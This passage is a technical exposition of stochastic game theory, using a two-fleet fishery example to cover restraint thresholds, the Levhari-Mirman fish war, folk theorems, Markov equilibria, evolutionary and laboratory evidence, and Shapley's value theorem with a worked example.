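The principle is also useful in applied work. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) uses it to rewrite a Markov perfect equilibrium as an equilibrium of a one-shot game, so that results about one-shot games apply and computation is simpler.

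### When restraint is an equilibrium

If both fleets always restrain, a healthy stock is worth V = 3/(1−γ) to each of them. A fleet that takes once and then goes back to restraining earns 5 now and keeps the stock with probability 1/2, for a total of 5 + γV/2. By the one-shot deviation principle, restraint is a stationary equilibrium exactly when

3 + γV ≥ 5 + γV/2, or γV ≥ 4.

Substituting V = 3/(1−γ) gives 3γ ≥ 4(1−γ), or γ ≥ 4/7.

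This is the same threshold as in the earlier comparison between restraining every year and taking every year. The two deviations have different payoffs, but they become profitable at the same point. The table shows fleet 1's payoffs when fleet 2 always restrains:

| Fleet 1's plan | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain every year | 4.29 | 15 |
| Take once, then restrain | 5.64 | 11 |
| Take every year | 5.88 | 8.33 |

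At γ = 0.3, taking every year is better than taking once, which is better than restraining. At γ = 0.8, the order is reversed.

A fleet that considers only the stage game, a prisoner's dilemma, takes at both discount factors. If both fleets reason this way, each earns 1 in the first year and nothing afterwards, which at γ = 0.8 is 14 less than it would earn under permanent restraint. Restraint is not the only stationary equilibrium at this discount factor, because different expectations about the future produce a different auxiliary game.

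At γ = 0.3, taking future payoffs into account is not enough to preserve the stock, even though both fleets would be better off restraining, with 4.29 each instead of 1. Taking once gives fleet 1 an extra 2 now and reduces its future payoffs by 0.64. Fleet 2 loses the 3 it would have earned this year and 0.64 later, but these losses appear in Q_2 and not in Q_1, because the discounted value of a player's action includes only the effects on that player's own payoffs.

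### The fish war

In the restraint equilibrium, fleet 1's action affects whether the stock will be healthy next year, but fleet 2 restrains whenever the stock is healthy. More generally, an action changes both the state the player will face and what the other players will do, since their strategies respond to that state. Both effects appear in Levhari and Mirman's model, in which a rival catches more when there are more fish.

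Let x be the stock at the start of the year, and let c_1 and c_2 be the two fleets' catches. The fish left in the water regrow to a stock of

x' = (x − c_1 − c_2)^α

next year, with α between 0 and 1. The units are such that a stock without fishing settles at 1. Fleet i's payoff for the year is log c_i, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one. The fleets affect each other only through the stock, and one fleet's catch does not lower the price of the other's.

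In *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, Amir and Nannerup (2000) solve the game directly for an infinite horizon, whereas Levhari and Mirman let the number of years grow. The derivation below uses the one-step identity.

1. Guess that the value of a stock x to each fleet has the form V(x) = A log x + B, with A and B still to find.
2. Write y = x − c_1 − c_2 for the fish left in the water. Since log(y^α) = α log y, fleet 1's value is Q_1 = log c_1 + αγA log y + γB.
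3. Catching slightly more raises the first term at the rate 1/c_1 and lowers the second at the rate αγA/y. At the best catch these are equal, so y = αγA c_1.
4. The fleets are identical, so look for an equilibrium in which both catch the same amount c. Then x = 2c + y = (2 + αγA)c, and each fleet catches the share 1/(2 + αγA) of the stock.
5. To find A, note that c and y are both fixed shares of x. The current payoff then contains log x once, and the continuation value contains it αγA times. So A = 1 + αγA, which gives A = 1/(1−αγ).
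6. Substituting A, each fleet catches (1−αγ)/(2−αγ) of the stock, and together they leave αγ/(2−αγ).

The guess in the first step is therefore consistent, and neither fleet gains by changing its catch in a single year. This does not yet prove an equilibrium, because Dall'Ara states the one-shot deviation principle for games with bounded stage payoffs, and log c falls without limit as the catch approaches zero. The cancelling sum still works here. It could fail only for a plan that drives the stock towards zero so fast that the stock's discounted logarithm does not vanish. The catches under such a plan would have to be just as small, so its total payoff would be minus infinity.

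If the two fleets managed the stock together, they would count the future loss to both of them. The condition in step 3 becomes 1/c = 2αγA/y, and the share left in the water rises to αγ. With γ = 0.95 and α = 0.8, so that αγ = 0.76, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| | Two rivals | Joint management |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the stock each fleet catches | 19.4% | 12% |
| Share left in the water | 61% | 76% |
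| Long-run stock at the start of a year | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Long-run yearly catch per fleet | 0.027 | 0.040 |

The rivals take a larger share of a much smaller stock, so in the long run each catches about a third less than under joint management.

These rivals leave most of the stock because they value future catches. With γ = 0 they would leave no fish. But even as γ approaches 1, the share two rivals leave rises only to α/(2−α), or 67%, which is less than joint managers leave at γ = 0.95. An observer who saw only how many fish were left could mistake two rivals with γ = 0.95 for a single owner with γ = 0.77.

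More rivals make the problem worse. *Fish Wars* extends the model to any number of countries, including countries that form coalitions. For n separate rivals, the derivation above gives a remaining share of αγ/(n − (n−1)αγ). With αγ = 0.76, five rivals leave 39% of the stock and ten leave 24%, even though each is as patient as before.

### Rivals who respond to the stock

We can separate the two future effects by asking what fleet 1 gains if it catches slightly less this year, leaving more fish for next year. If fleet 2's catch were fixed, fleet 1 could catch all of the extra fish next year without changing later stocks. But fleet 2 catches 19.4% of whatever stock there is, so fleet 1 can catch only 80.6% of the extra fish without changing later stocks.

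Let λ = 0.194 be the share that fleet 2 catches, and let c and c' be fleet 1's catches this year and next. One more fish left in the water adds αy^(α−1) fish to next year's stock, and fleet 1 can catch 1−λ of them. At the best catch, fleet 1 neither gains nor loses by moving a little of its catch to next year, so

1/c = γ × αy^(α−1) × (1−λ)/c'.

Fleet 1 catches the same share of the stock every year, so c/c' = x/x' = x/y^α. The condition then becomes y/x = αγ(1−λ), which is 0.76 × 0.806 ≈ 0.61. The effect on the stock alone would lead the fleets to leave 76% of it, but the rival's response reduces this to 61%.

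Amir and Nannerup removed that response by having each fleet commit at the start to a catch for every future year. An extra fish saved by fleet 1 then no longer raises fleet 2's catch, so the factor 1−λ disappears and the equilibrium leaves αγ of the stock. This is the joint optimum, even though each fleet still cares only about itself. All the overuse in the model therefore comes from the way each fleet's catch responds to the stock.

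Fleets do better when they ignore new information about the stock, because when both can respond to the stock, each knows that the other will catch part of whatever it saves, which makes saving less attractive. Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could require fleets to submit binding catch plans for several years. No fleet could gain by breaking its plan while the others kept theirs, whereas under ordinary quotas a fleet often does best to exceed its quota when the others comply.

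The proposal depends heavily on the model. Amir and Nannerup note that the result would not hold if fleets also affected each other through the market, and that such plans lose many of their advantages when the stock changes unpredictably. After a bad breeding season, a catch fixed years earlier could be a dangerously large share of the remaining fish. Fleets could also reduce overuse and still be able to respond by threatening to punish excessive catches, as in the version of the game Cave studied.

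In the model so far, rivalry shrinks the stock but never wipes it out, because small stocks regrow very quickly. Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock that multiplies by a constant factor g each year, so that x' = gy. Joint managers leave a share γ of the stock, and two rivals leave γ/(2−γ), so the stock is multiplied each year by gγ under joint management and by gγ/(2−γ) under rivalry. (Amir and Nannerup print these two factors the wrong way round.) If γ = 0.95 and the fish multiply by 1.08 a year, a jointly managed stock grows by 2.6% a year, while two equally patient rivals shrink it by 2.3% a year until almost nothing is left. At this γ, the stock grows under joint management and shrinks under rivalry for any natural growth rate between about 5.3% and 10.5%.

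## How a stochastic game differs from repeating one fixed game

Suppose that the stock in the fishery game stays Good whatever the fleets do. They then play the same prisoner's dilemma every year. This is a repeated game, the single-state case of a stochastic game, so P(s|s,a) = 1 for every joint action a and the value of an action becomes

Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + γV_i(s).

The second term is the same for every joint action, so it adds a constant to all of player i's payoffs in the auxiliary game and doesn't change how any two actions compare. The auxiliary game therefore has the same equilibria as the stage game. If both fleets use stationary strategies, the only equilibrium is for both to take every year, even at γ = 0.99, where each fleet earns 100 in total instead of the 300 it would earn under permanent restraint.

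### Transitions that don't depend on actions

The same argument works with many states, as long as the players can't influence which one comes next. Suppose the weather alone decides whether the stock is healthy next year. The transition probability is then P(s'|s), without an a, and

Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s) V_i(s').

The sum depends on the current state but not on the actions, so it is again constant within each auxiliary game. Stationary strategies therefore form an equilibrium exactly when they prescribe a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every state. The discount factor does not affect which stationary strategies are equilibria.

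The result also holds for one player at a time. If player i's own action has no effect on the next state, given what the others are doing, then player i's best reply in a stationary equilibrium is a best reply in the stage game. The other players may still have reasons to consider the future effects of their actions.

So patience alone doesn't produce restraint. A fleet gives up a payoff now only if doing so raises its future payoffs, either by changing the state or by changing how the other fleet behaves later in the same state. A repeated game has only the second effect, and stationary strategies rule it out.

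### Three thresholds for restraint

Suppose each fleet follows a trigger strategy, in which it restrains until either fleet takes and then takes every year after that. We can compare this strategy's results in the repeated game and in the fishery game.

In the repeated game, permanent restraint is worth 3/(1−γ) to each fleet. A fleet that takes earns 5 now and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + γ/(1−γ). Restraint is at least as good if

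3/(1−γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1−γ), or 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, or γ ≥ 1/2.

The threat is credible because the stage game has an equilibrium in which both fleets take, so neither gains by restraining once the punishment has begun.

In the fishery game, a fleet that takes also puts the stock at risk. With probability 1/2 the stock is Depleted and worth nothing. Otherwise both fleets take in the following year, earn 1 each, and deplete it for certain. Taking is therefore worth 5 + γ/2, and restraint is at least as good if

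3/(1−γ) ≥ 5 + γ/2.

Multiplying out gives γ² + 9γ − 4 ≥ 0, so γ must be at least (√97 − 9)/2 ≈ 0.424. This threat is also credible, because a surviving stock is worth only 1 to each fleet if both plan to take. In the auxiliary game, taking is better against either action whenever γv is below 2.

Without any punishment, the fishery game has the threshold of 4/7 found earlier. The three cases are easiest to compare at γ = 0.5, where taking gains a fleet 2 in the current year:

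| | Value next year after restraining | Expected value next year after taking | Discounted loss from taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated game, trigger strategy | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Fishery game, no punishment | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Fishery game, trigger strategy | 6 | 0.5 | 2.75 |

At this discount factor, the risk to the stock alone is not enough to deter a fleet, the rival's reaction alone is just enough, and the two together are more than enough. Their effects don't simply add up, because the rival can punish only if the stock survives. But the punishment is also harsher in the fishery game, where the fleets can earn 1 each from mutual taking only once.

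No other threat would lower the thresholds of 1/2 and 0.424, because the trigger strategies already limit a fleet to what it can always secure for itself. That is 1 a year in the repeated game, which it can get by taking, and 1 in total from a Good stock in the fishery game.

When γ is between 0.424 and 4/7, taking every year is the only stationary equilibrium of the fishery game. At γ = 0.5, this equilibrium gives each fleet a payoff of 1, while the trigger strategies make permanent restraint an equilibrium that gives each fleet 6. Letting the fleets remember the past can therefore matter more than a moderate change in the discount factor.

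### What changes if the stock can recover

The state deters taking so strongly in the fishery game partly because depletion is permanent. Suppose instead that a Depleted stock becomes Good again with probability ρ each year, whatever the fleets do. Let V be the value of a Good stock and D the value of a Depleted one when both fleets always restrain in Good. Then V = 3/(1−γ) and D = γ(ρV + (1−ρ)D), which gives

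V − D = 3/(1 − (1−ρ)γ).

Taking once gains 2 now and costs γ(V−D)/2 later. Restraint without punishment is therefore an equilibrium if γ(V−D) ≥ 4, or

γ ≥ 4/(7 − 4ρ).

The minimum discount factor is 4/7 when ρ = 0, as before, and rises to 0.61 when ρ = 0.1 and 0.8 when ρ = 0.5. If ρ is 3/4 or more, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The damage is then so brief that even very patient fleets take, unless they also expect their rival to react.

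As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit, but V − D approaches 3/ρ, which is 30 when ρ = 0.1. A temporary change of state therefore reduces a patient player's total discounted payoff by a limited amount, while a reaction that lowers the player's average payoff forever reduces it by an amount that grows without limit. In games where every state can recur, future reactions therefore deter patient players much more than temporary changes of state do.

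### Folk theorems for repeated games

The trigger strategy is one case of a general result, that patient players can sustain almost any reasonable outcome of a repeated game. Game theorists knew this in the 1950s, but nobody had published it, so they called it the folk theorem. Payoffs here are normalised.

A pair of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing or alternating between outcomes of the stage game. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. No equilibrium can give a player less than this. The folk theorem concerns feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff.

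In 1971 the economist James Friedman proved a version with simple strategies. For any feasible payoffs that are better for every player than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game, the players follow a plan that produces those payoffs, and if anyone deviates, they play that Nash equilibrium forever. If γ is close enough to 1, the permanent loss outweighs any gain from a single deviation. For example, fleet 2 could restrain every year while fleet 1 takes every other year. Fleet 1 then averages 4 and fleet 2 averages 1.5. Both exceed the equilibrium payoff of 1, so sufficiently patient fleets can sustain even this unequal arrangement.

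Some outcomes need harsher threats because they give a player less than any Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Players could threaten to hold a deviator to the minimax payoff forever, but this may hurt the punishers so much that they would not carry it out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, solved this problem by requiring strategies to form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is an equilibrium after every history, including those in which someone has already deviated.

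In a two-player game, if one player deviates, the players hold each other to their minimax payoffs for a fixed number of stages and then return to the original plan. If either refuses to take part in the punishment, it starts again. Each player accepts the punishment because completing it is the quickest way back to the better payoffs of the original plan.

With three or more players, it may be impossible for all of them to punish each other at once. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore use strategies that reward the punishers afterwards. This requires that each player's payoff can be varied separately, a condition called full dimensionality.

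A three-player game shows why this condition matters. Each player chooses A or B, and all earn 1 if they all match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions. But whatever probabilities the players use, at least two of them each choose the same action with probability 1/2 or more. The remaining player can choose that action too and earn at least 1/4 on average. If w is the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, then w ≥ (1−γ)/4 + γw, so w ≥ 1/4. No equilibrium produces an average of 0.1, however patient the players are, because their payoffs are identical and they can't reward the punishers without also rewarding the player who deviated.

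These theorems describe the range of things patient players could do, without predicting which they will do. The same repeated prisoner's dilemma has equilibria in which both players always show restraint, equilibria in which both always take, and many unequal arrangements in between.

### Folk theorems for stochastic games

A deviator in a stochastic game can gain a payoff now and also steer the game towards a state that suits them. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, showed that a folk theorem still holds in a wide range of such games. The result requires both the feasible average payoffs and the minimax payoffs to become independent of the starting state as players become very patient (as γ approaches 1).

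Irreducibility is one way to guarantee this. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, define a game as irreducible if no single player can prevent the others from moving it, with positive probability and possibly over several stages, from any state to any other. The original fishery game is not irreducible, because no one can move it out of Depleted. The version with recovery is irreducible because, whatever one fleet does, the other can endanger a Good stock by taking, and a Depleted stock sometimes recovers.

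With ρ = 0.1 and both fleets restraining, a Depleted stock is worth 47% as much as a Good one at γ = 0.9, 91% at γ = 0.99 and 99% at γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the minimax payoff also becomes the same from both states, about 0.09 a year, which is what a fleet earns on average if both always take. Very patient fleets can therefore sustain any feasible division that gives each more than 0.09 a year.

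Fudenberg and Yamamoto also allow for players who don't see each other's actions, as do Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2011) in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*. In their models, players may see only a public signal that depends partly on chance, such as the price of fish at the harbour market. Punishment then requires signals that make it possible to detect a deviation statistically and to tell one player's deviations from another's.

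The next state can be such evidence. In an example from the working paper by Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009), two players take turns being in control. The player in control can choose a selfish action that gives both players 1, or a favour that lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Control passes to the other player with probability 0.9 after the selfish action and 0.1 after a favour. The players see who is in control but not each other's actions.

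If both players always do the favour, each is in control half the time and earns 1.5 on average, instead of 1. Sufficiently patient players can get as close to 1.5 as they like, because a player who stays in control for a long time has probably been doing favours. If the probability of passing control were the same after both actions, the state would give no information about past actions, and the only equilibrium payoff of the type studied would be 1 each.

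In all these theorems γ approaches 1 while the transition probabilities stay fixed, so patient players expect to pass through every state many times. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, studied a different limit, in which the stages become shorter while the players' interest rate and the rate of state changes per year stay fixed. The discount factor per stage still approaches 1, but a depleted fishery remains depleted for as many years as before. They proved a folk theorem for this case too, using a different definition of the feasible and minimax payoffs. A modeller who uses a high γ should therefore ask whether it represents very patient players or frequent decisions.

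### Irreversible moves

An irreversible move can remove the later stages in which players would reward or punish each other. Suppose the two fleets choose only once, and their choices fix their yearly payoffs forever. If both restrain, each earns 3. If one takes and the other restrains, the taker earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both take, each earns 1. This is a stochastic game with a starting state and four absorbing states.

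All payoffs from the single choice are multiplied by 1/(1−γ), so taking is better against either action at every discount factor. The only equilibrium gives each fleet an average of 1. An average of 3 each is feasible and well above the minimax payoff of 1, but patience doesn't help the fleets reach it, because neither can react to the other's choice.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last stage has the same weakness. In the last stage, both players take because nothing comes after it. Since nothing they did earlier changes this, they also take in the stage before it, and so on back to the first. If the game is modelled as a stochastic game, its state includes the stage number, which only increases. Fudenberg and Yamamoto note that irreversible changes allow this kind of backward reasoning, which has no real counterpart in infinitely repeated games.

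Irreversibility can also shrink the set of feasible payoffs. In the repeated game, patient fleets could sustain average payoffs of 4 and 1.5 by letting fleet 1 take every other year. In the fishery game, the same plan halves the stock's chance of survival every two years. Even as γ approaches 1, the plan's total payoff is only about 13 for fleet 1 and 3 for fleet 2, so both normalised payoffs approach zero.

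The fleets earn different amounts only in years when exactly one of them takes, and each such year destroys the stock with probability 1/2. The expected number of such years is therefore at most two, so the fleets' expected totals can't differ by more than 10. Under permanent restraint, each total grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Very patient fleets must therefore receive nearly equal average payoffs. The full-dimensionality condition fails, even though permanent restraint is an equilibrium.

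Irreversible moves therefore don't always make restraint harder. The permanent loss of the stock lowers the threshold in the fishery game, while the permanent legal choice makes restraint impossible. The effect depends on whether a fleet that restrains itself can still respond later. Folk theorems that assume irreducibility exclude both cases, and *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) argues that games where actions have irreversible effects deserve study too.

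### Should strategies depend only on the state?

Applied researchers usually avoid the large set of equilibria in the folk theorems by considering only stationary ones. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, give the fullest defence of this choice. Some of their reasons are practical. The restriction often leaves few equilibria, which sharpens the model's predictions. It also isolates the effect of the state, since nothing else can influence behaviour, and leaves fewer parameters to estimate.

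They also defend the restriction to stationary strategies on principle. These strategies are the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality. Players who use them never respond to an irrelevant event merely because others do, and they behave the same way after any two histories that leave them with the same options and preferences.

Maskin and Tirole discuss an objection by the economist Ariel Rubinstein that a simple strategy can require strange beliefs from the other players. Suppose a bargainer's stationary strategy is to demand 50% of a surplus, but the bargainer has demanded 60% in each of the first 17 rounds. The other side must still expect a demand of 50% in the next round, as if it had learned nothing from the first 17. Maskin and Tirole reply that the example describes players who are unsure about each other's preferences. If the model includes this uncertainty, beliefs about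 preferences are part of the relevant history and change with experience. This answers the objection when the uncertainty is about preferences, but players can also be unsure which of several equilibria the others are playing.

Tiny changes in the payoffs can also make the restriction meaningless. Suppose a fleet's costs this year differ by one cent depending on whether its rival took fish last year. Last year's action is then part of the state, and a strategy that punishes it counts as stationary. Maskin and Tirole respond that minor causes should have minor effects. A cent should change behaviour only slightly, so the modeller should look for equilibria close to a stationary equilibrium of the original game. They prove that such equilibria exist for almost all payoffs in the finite games they study.

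Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) consider the existing strategic reasons for the restriction to Markov equilibria limited, and in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* they derive it from other assumptions. In their model, only one player moves at a time, all players except possibly one live for a limited time and can't see the distant past, and every player's payoffs have small random components that nobody else sees. These components almost always leave a player with a single best action, so that action will depend on an irrelevant past event only if some later player's action also does. But eventually nobody remembers the event, so no player's action can depend on it, and all the equilibria that survive the random components are stationary.

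The argument fails when players move simultaneously, as they do in the standard stochastic game. Each fleet can then respond to last year's catch because the other fleet does so at the same time, and no later player has to remember that catch. In games like the fishery game, stationarity therefore remains an assumption about behaviour, which researchers can compare with what populations and people do.

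### Evolving populations

In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues (2018) simulated a population of 100 players who copied strategies that earned more than their own and occasionally tried new ones at random, rather than working out equilibria. A strategy could depend on the current state and on both players' previous actions, and players made the wrong move with probability 0.001. Future payoffs were not discounted in most of the simulations, including this one.

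Cooperating reduced a player's payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 2 in the better of two games and 1.2 in the worse one. The players were in the better game only if both had cooperated in the previous round. When players repeated either game alone, little cooperation evolved. When their actions decided which game came next, the population moved towards full cooperation.

An important strategy in these simulations is "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise. Suppose both players use it and one of them defects once. That player gains 1 in that round by not cooperating. In the next round both defect, so the player loses the 1 that mutual cooperation would have earned in the better game. In the round after that they cooperate again, but in the worse game, where each earns 0.2 instead of 1. These losses total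 1.8, with 1 due to the other player's reaction and 0.8 due to the worse game.

If only the better game is repeated, the loss is 1, equal to the gain, and if only the worse game is repeated, the loss is 0.2. For a cost c and benefits b_1 and b_2 in the better and worse games, the same steps give the stability condition 2b_1 − b_2 ≥ 2c, compared with b ≥ 2c for a single repeated game with benefit b.

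Hilbe and colleagues also tested all eight rules under which the number of cooperators alone determines the next game. Players spent more time in the better game under six of them, but cooperation evolved under only two. In both, mutual cooperation led to the better game and mutual defection to the worse one. A better environment therefore doesn't make players cooperate unless their own actions bring it about.

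In a version with four players and five states, the researchers varied how quickly defection reduced the benefits of cooperation. Cooperation reached 90% when the benefits fell immediately, and 77% and 68% in two cases where they fell more slowly. It reached only 15% when the benefits stayed high in every state, even though cooperation was most productive in that case.

In another version, which closely resembles the fishery game, any defection moved the players with probability q to a state in which they could earn nothing more. Average payoffs were highest when q was small but positive, probably because some risk of collapse discourages defection, while a large risk makes a single mistake more likely to end a profitable relationship. The fishery game as defined here has no mistakes, so it does not show this drawback of a high risk of collapse.

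These simulations support the idea that effects on the state and reactions to history reinforce each other. It is less clear how common the result is in nature, since it depends on what players know and how they learn. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) studied players who may not know the current state. Even among simple two-state games, they found some where cooperation was possible only with precise information about the state and others where it was most common with no such information.

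### Laboratory experiments

People also respond to how their actions affect the state. In *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, Vespa and Wilson (2019) recruited 252 students to play prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. Each game had a Low state and a High state with larger payoffs, and continued after each round with probability 0.75. Every student played 15 games with changing partners.

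The researchers compared three transition rules. Under one, the state stayed fixed throughout a game. Under another, it started Low and was then drawn at random each round. Under the third, both players had to cooperate to move from Low to High, and the state returned to Low only if both defected. They also varied how tempting it was to defect in High. Students cooperated at these rates in the last five games:

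| What determines the state | Lower temptation | Higher temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for the whole game | 60% | 35% |
| Random draw each round | 56% | 38% |
| The players' actions | 63% | 61% |

Permanent cooperation is possible in equilibrium in every case with lower temptation, but with higher temptation it is possible only when the players' actions determine the state. The results follow this pattern closely. Higher temptation reduced cooperation by 25 percentage points when the state was fixed and by 18 when it was random, but by only 2 when the players controlled it.

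In all six treatments, the only stationary equilibrium is to defect in both states, so a model limited to stationary equilibria predicts no cooperation and no differences between the transition rules. The experiment is strong evidence against that restriction in small games of this type. But trigger strategies don't explain all the results either, since about a quarter of choices in the High state were cooperative even where no equilibrium supports cooperation in that state.

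Experience in one state also affected behaviour in the other. When the state was fixed, the Low game had the same payoffs under both levels of temptation, but cooperation in it was 64% among students whose High games had the lower temptation and 46% among those whose High games had the higher one. This difference was absent at the start and appeared as students gained experience of the High game. Equilibrium analysis of each fixed game on its own doesn't predict this spillover.

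*Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games* (Vespa and Wilson, 2017) describes an earlier experiment using a game whose stationary equilibrium depends on the state. In the main version, players again moved from Low to High if both cooperated and returned to Low only if both defected. In High, mutual cooperation paid each player 200 cents, while defecting against a cooperator paid 280. A single defection could not change the state, so players using stationary strategies had no future loss to weigh against the extra 80 cents. In Low, a single defection kept both players out of High. The only symmetric stationary equilibrium without randomisation is therefore to cooperate in Low and defect in High.

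About a fifth of the choice sequences matched this equilibrium. More than 60% of the strategies the researchers estimated from the data keep the game in High through continued cooperation when paired with each other. Most of these respond to the other player's past actions. Cooperation fell substantially when the researchers removed the players' influence on the state by making it random or fixed.

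The same study found that students used stationary strategies more often when the players influenced each other only through the state, with no direct effect on each other's current payoffs. Levhari and Mirman's fish war has this structure and many possible stock levels. Vespa and Wilson report that stationary strategies could account for most subjects' choices in an earlier laboratory version of that model. They found a similar pattern in other experiments with many states, where strategies that respond to the full history are harder to coordinate. Levhari and Mirman's assumption that each side responds only to the stock is therefore easier to defend in their own model than in the two-state fishery game.

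## Solving zero-sum games by dynamic programming

In the fishery game, both fleets can gain from remembering the past, because each can reward the other for restraint. Players in a zero-sum game cannot both gain this way, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Shapley proved in 1953 that such a game has a definite value in every state, and that each player can secure it with a stationary strategy. His proof also gives a way to compute the values.

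Let r(s,a,b) be the amount that player 2 pays player 1 when they choose actions a and b in state s, and let P(s'|s,a,b) be the chance that s' comes next. There are finitely many states and actions, and both players discount by the same γ. For any guess V at the values of the states, define

(TV)(s) = val[ r(s,a,b) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a,b) V(s') ].

The expression in brackets is the auxiliary game at s, written as a matrix with one entry for each pair of actions. The Shapley operator T maps a guess for every state's value to the values of the resulting auxiliary games.

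Shapley's theorem states that exactly one V satisfies TV = V, and that this V, written V*, gives the value of the stochastic game from each starting state. It also states that a player can secure V* against any opponent, including one whose strategy depends on history, by using in each state a mixed action that is optimal in that state's auxiliary game at V*.

### The proof

1. **The value of a matrix game moves by at most the largest change in its entries.** Suppose the matrices B and C differ by at most d in every entry. Player 1 can take a mixed action that is optimal in C and use it in B. Against any reply, the expected payoff is an average of entries, so it is at most d lower in B than in C. Hence val(B) ≥ val(C) − d. Swapping the two matrices gives |val(B) − val(C)| ≤ d.
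2. **The Shapley operator shrinks distances by γ.** Let ‖V−W‖ be the largest gap between two guesses V and W in any state. The auxiliary games they produce at s have the same stage payoffs, so their entries differ only by γ Σ P(s'|s,a,b)(V(s')−W(s')). This is at most γ‖V−W‖ in size, because the probabilities add up to 1. By step 1, ‖TV−TW‖ ≤ γ‖V−W‖. An operator with this property is a contraction.
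3. **There is exactly one fixed point.** Start from any guess and apply T again and again. Each change is at most γ times the one before, so the changes have a finite sum and the guesses settle at a limit V* with TV* = V*. If W were another fixed point, then ‖V*−W‖ = ‖TV*−TW‖ ≤ γ‖V*−W‖, which is possible only if the distance is zero.
4. **The fixed point is the value.** Let player 1 use an optimal mixed action of the auxiliary game at V* in every state. Then at every stage t, whatever player 2 does and for whatever reason, E[r_t] ≥ E[V*(s_t)] − γE[V*(s_{t+1})], where r_t is the payoff at that stage. This is Takahashi's inequality with the sign reversed, so the same cancelling sum shows that player 1 secures V*(s_0). If player 2 plays optimally in the auxiliary games instead, the inequality holds in its original direction, and player 1 can expect at most V*(s_0).

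In Shapley's original argument, as Kalogiannis presents it, the game is assumed to stop after t stages, with a final payment equal to the discounted value of the state that would have come next. The stationary strategy is optimal in this shorter game, and the difference in payoff between the two games goes to zero as t grows.

The theorem has a converse for stationary strategies. *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* (Vrieze, 1987) shows that a stationary strategy that is optimal from every starting state must use an optimal mixed action in every state's auxiliary game.

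The contraction also bounds the effect of errors in the model's payoffs. If every stage payoff is correct to within ε, the values are correct to within ε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the payoffs can shift a value by as much as 1.

### Bellman's equation as the one-player case

If player 2 has only one action in every state, each auxiliary game has a single column and its value is simply its largest entry. The fixed-point equation becomes

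V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') ],

which is the equation Richard Bellman introduced for one-player decision problems in the 1950s. Renault points out that this is why one player never needs to randomise. With a single column, some definite action is always optimal.

Replacing max with val makes T harder to compute. Taking a maximum means comparing a few numbers, while finding the value of a matrix game generally means solving a linear program (maximising a linear expression under linear constraints), and we must do this for every state each time we apply T. Optimal strategies may also have to be random, and the values can be irrational even when all the data are rational, as a very small game shows.

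### A worked example

In a variant of matching pennies with γ = 0.5, player 2 pays 1 if both players show the same side and nothing if they show different sides. They play again if both show heads. Otherwise, the game ends.

Let v be the value while the game is still running. The auxiliary game is

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 + v/2 | 0 |
| **Tails** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability x. The expected payoff is x(1 + v/2) if player 2 shows heads and 1−x if player 2 shows tails. Player 1 secures the most by making these equal, which gives x = 1/(2 + v/2) and a value of 1−x = (2+v)/(4+v). At the fixed point this value must be v itself:

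v = (2+v)/(4+v), or v² + 3v − 2 = 0.

Because no payoff is negative, v is the positive solution, (√17 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.5616. Player 1 therefore shows heads with probability 1 − v ≈ 0.438, and by symmetry so does player 2.

In the stage game, both players would show heads half the time. When matching on heads is worth 1.28 instead of 1, player 1 shows heads less often, because player 2 has more reason to avoid heads. If player 1 kept showing heads half the time, player 2 could always show tails, and player 1 would earn only 0.5. Player 1 therefore has to show tails more than half the time, just often enough that player 2 gains nothing by favouring either side.

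Player 2 loses more than player 1 by ignoring the future. If player 2 shows heads half the time, player 1 can always show heads and earn w = ½(1 + w/2), which gives w = 0.667. This is 0.105 more than the value, whereas player 1 loses at most 0.062 by ignoring the future.

### Why the value can be irrational

The payoffs, probabilities and γ in this game are all rational, but the value contains √17. Player 1's probability x multiplies 1 + v/2, and both x and v are unknown, so the resulting equation is quadratic. Games with more states or actions can produce equations of higher degree. Adding, multiplying and dividing rational numbers gives only rational numbers, so no finite sequence of these operations can produce the exact value.

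In a one-player problem, rational data always give rational values, because the values of an optimal deterministic strategy solve a system of linear equations.

Raghavan's *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* explains that several classes of games also keep this property. In one of them, a single player controls all the transitions. Suppose the payoffs in the example stay the same, but play continues whenever player 1 shows heads and ends whenever player 1 shows tails. The auxiliary game then has entries 1 + v/2 and v/2 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. Its value is (1 + v/2)/2, which is linear in v, and setting it equal to v gives v = 2/3.

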